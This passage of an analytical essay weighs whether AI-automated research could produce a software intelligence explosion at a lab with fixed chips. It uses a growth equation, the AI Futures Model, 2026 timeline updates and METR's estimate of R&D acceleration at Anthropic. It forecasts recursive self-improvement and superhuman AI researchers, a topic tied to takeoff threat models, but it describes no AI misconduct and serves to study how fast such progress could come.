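That comparison leaves out the rapid growth in labs' experiment compute, which drove much of the progress. A ratio that credits all the progress to researchers is therefore too high for a lab whose chips are fixed. Forethought treats fixed compute as one of two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with the months it could take to train each new generation of AI. It answers both by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for experiments and training runs.

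Better experiment selection satisfies the condition only if it keeps improving. Each generation of AI has to improve selection, or reduce the compute that experiments need, by enough to offset new ideas becoming harder to find.

### A model with the chips held fixed

The production function in the previous section describes research at a single moment, so it can't show whether progress accelerates. For that, a model has to let past discoveries change what the same chips and researchers can achieve. Economists usually start from an equation by Charles Jones, in which the stock of ideas grows faster with more capital and labour, and slower as ideas become harder to find. For a lab whose AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, it reduces to:

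growth rate of A = c × A^(κγ + λδ − β)

A is the stock of ideas, measured here by the efficiency of the algorithms, and c is a constant. The other symbols are:

- β, how much harder new ideas become to find as the stock grows
- κ and λ, how strongly progress responds to experiment compute and to research labour
- γ, how much further better algorithms stretch the same chips when the lab runs experiments
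- δ, how much better algorithms add to the effective labour of AI researchers, by letting the lab run more copies or by making each copy more capable

Progress accelerates if κγ + λδ exceeds β. Suppose β is 1, κ is two-thirds and λ is one-third, which matches the share of research spending that Ho and Whitfill attribute to compute. Then δ must exceed 3 − 2γ for progress to accelerate.

| Effect of doubling algorithmic efficiency on the compute an experiment needs | γ | δ must exceed |
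|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 1 | 1 |
| Cuts it by 29% | 0.5 | 2 |
| None | 0 | 3 |

For δ to be 1, doubling efficiency only has to let the lab run twice as many AI researchers. For δ to be 2, each doubling of efficiency has to quadruple effective labour, so the AI researchers also have to become better at research.

The outcome therefore depends mainly on δ, which is also the hardest parameter to estimate. Economists have rough estimates from other fields of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and a lab could measure γ by checking how much compute its experiments need with newer algorithms. But in other fields, discoveries don't directly improve the minds of the people who make the next ones, so we can't get a value for δ from history.

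Better triage can count towards δ, as more capable labour, or γ, as more useful compute, but not both. The equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is lower, a sustained acceleration depends more on γ.

Any of these values could change over time. β should rise as algorithms approach the limits of what the chips can do, so an acceleration could start and later stop.

### How the AI Futures Model represents taste

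The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research becomes fully automated during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December of that year, makes research taste the main driver of a fast takeoff. It divides the future into three stages:

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading lab's entire coding staff.
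2. **Automating taste.** This stage ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose taste matches that of the lab's best human researcher and which makes all the human researchers obsolete.
3. **Self-improvement.** AI systems improve themselves until they approach the limits of intelligence.

The forecasters focus on taste because coding helps less and less once experiments have to wait for chips. An automated coder can implement any proposal, but people still choose which ones to run. How long this second stage lasts depends on how much scarce compute limits the benefit of automated coding, how good AI taste is when coding becomes automatic, and how quickly that taste improves.

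The model measures an AI's taste in standard deviations from the median human researcher. Suppose the best researcher at a lab is three standard deviations above the median and gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. The model's next milestone, a superintelligent AI researcher, is twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, which puts it nine standard deviations above the median. If every three standard deviations multiply the value of an experiment by 3.7, that AI would get about 51 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. This figure comes from extending the trend well past any human data, since only about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above the median in a normal distribution.

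The forecasters examined whether taste alone could sustain an acceleration by combining estimates of the gap between top and median researchers, how quickly AI taste improves, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. They based the estimate for AI taste on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. They then estimated how long each doubling of the factor by which AI speeds up research would take, with no extra compute and no better coding. In the median case, each doubling takes 20% longer than the last, so taste alone isn't enough. But each doubling is faster than the last in 38% of simulations, and in 17% the doubling times shrink at least as steeply as in the group's earlier model for *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

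The forecasters say that only some parameter values have an empirical basis and the rest are intuitive guesses, so the 38% mostly summarises their own uncertainty. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, trusts the model less for the speed of takeoff than for its starting date, and wants to think more about delays that extra compute can't remove. His colleague Eli Lifland notes that the model doesn't separately account for data shortages, which could slow progress, or for AI that improves chip production, which could speed it up. Labs with plenty of AI labour might also turn to research that needs less compute. Lifland therefore raised the chance of going from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years from the model's 43% to 60%.

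### How the forecasts moved in 2026

With median parameters, the December model predicted superhuman coding about five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. About one year of that difference came from adding experiment compute as an input to progress.

The forecasts then moved steadily earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Progress was still slower than in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace on quantitative measures, and later at about 75%.

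*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) added a forecast of when an automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated a current speed-up of 2, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. After weighing other evidence, his median was November 2027, while Lifland's was January 2030. The update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because in the revised model a lab must train a new AI before it can benefit from better algorithms.

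The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

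Their main evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal performance data, compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. In August, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

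They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

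These methods rely heavily on recent data from one company, so they agree more than independent methods would. The last method is the most fragile. The observation had less than a 4% chance under its model, so the model may be wrong, and the few runs that fit the observation may fit it for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's error but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to show a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted date became later.

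None of these methods tests how well AI chooses experiments. In the median run that fitted the November speed-up, AI's taste in experiments matched a median researcher's by September 2026, but the forecasters inferred that level from the overall pace of progress. A lab with more chips than they assumed could progress just as fast with worse AI taste.

### Was it better AI or more chips?

According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treated the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other labs' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

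METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. But Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. He expects researcher productivity and experiment compute to rise together, because a lab has good reason to give more chips to researchers who become more productive. Using a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, he calculates that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, with no change in AI assistance.

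Whether extra chips produced much of Anthropic's acceleration matters a great deal for the feedback condition. If they did, the lab would have to keep adding chips to sustain the acceleration, which would then be weak evidence for a loop that runs on better algorithms alone.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has made researchers several times as productive. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli had earlier shown that a sevenfold speed-up in labour could explain METR's result, but he now finds a speed-up that large implausible because, by his calculation, it would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI.

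OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speed-up of about 1.3, which would make overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast. The comparison leaves out the benefit of GPT-5.2 itself, so he expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. If his two effects multiply, progress would be about 1.4 times as fast. That matches METR's estimate with other labs' models included, but not its main estimate of 2. Outsiders don't know how fast Anthropic's experiment compute grew, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

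METR looked for signs that the acceleration would soon stop. It observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further increase, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is useful evidence about the next year at a company that keeps acquiring chips, but weak evidence about a lab whose chip supply has stopped growing.

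### Checkable and open-ended work

Much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable work and on open-ended work. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) likewise expects rapid progress from AI-assisted research without a fast takeoff.

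Figures from inside the labs suggest a large gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on internal work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons, which measure how long a task would take a person if an AI can complete it with a given reliability. At 80% reliability, the horizon projected from benchmark scores was 33 times the one OpenAI measured on its own internal work, and 41 times the one Google measured. The gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. Staff may give agents the work they find most troublesome, which could explain some of the gap, but this effect would have to be very strong to produce a 33-fold difference on its own.

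The same divide appears in triage. Models predict the results of specific changes fairly well, but no study has shown that they choose well among free-standing projects. Suppose a lab spends half its research time on work with a clear score and half on open-ended work. If AI made the first half ten times as fast and left the second unchanged, research overall would be only 1.8 times as fast.

Scarce compute adds to this limit. OpenAI warns that its overall progress probably won't keep pace with the growth in code and experiments, because research has many potential bottlenecks, and it expects compute to matter more as the others ease. When agents can implement every proposal within hours, more proposals compete for each GPU-hour, so each GPU-hour becomes more valuable and a badly chosen experiment wastes more.

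### Three levels of AI selection

How fast a takeoff could be depends on how good AI becomes at choosing experiments. The next table covers the same lab as before, which has a fixed stock of chips and would need 12 months for its next doubling of efficiency. The lab's pace is assumed to rise in proportion to the value it gets from each experiment. The starting gains are 1.6, from Foster and colleagues' agent, and 3.7, an illustrative figure for top-level taste.

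| AI selection | First doubling | Each later doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below expert level | 7.5 months | 20% longer | 97 months |
| Matches the best experts | 3.2 months | 20% longer | 42 months |
| Far exceeds them and keeps improving | 3.2 months | 20% shorter | 13 months |

If AIs remain worse than experts at choosing which ideas to run, people will still choose the research direction, and AI will help mainly by screening specific changes, writing code and stopping failed runs. The lab gets a useful one-off gain, but after that its pace depends on how fast it gets chips and how many proposals its best researchers can consider. Progress could still be rapid by historical standards, because labs are buying chips quickly, but a software intelligence explosion would be unlikely.

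If AI matches the best experts, the lab can apply their level of judgement to every experiment, including the thousands of small decisions that its best people never see. The real gain would probably be smaller than 3.7, because good researchers already make many of the important choices. In the table, a one-off gain of 3.7 lets the lab make its algorithms 128 times as efficient in three and a half years instead of almost 13. But each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the last, and by the ninth the lab is slower than it was at the start. To keep up the pace, it would need more chips or even better research taste.

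If AI far exceeds the experts and keeps improving, the feedback condition could hold and most of the progress could happen within about a year. Training time would slow this down. If each doubling takes at least three months because the lab has to train a new model, seven doublings take about 21 months instead of 13.

Such an AI would also need to propose better ideas or design tests that use less compute, because once most experiments succeed, rejecting bad proposals can't raise the value of each experiment much further.

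A lab may face different cases in different parts of its work. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was already better than the human experts at choosing the next experiment. The first case may still hold for choosing which problem to work on. A lab in that position could improve its existing training recipe very quickly but still have to wait for a person to notice that it needed a different one.
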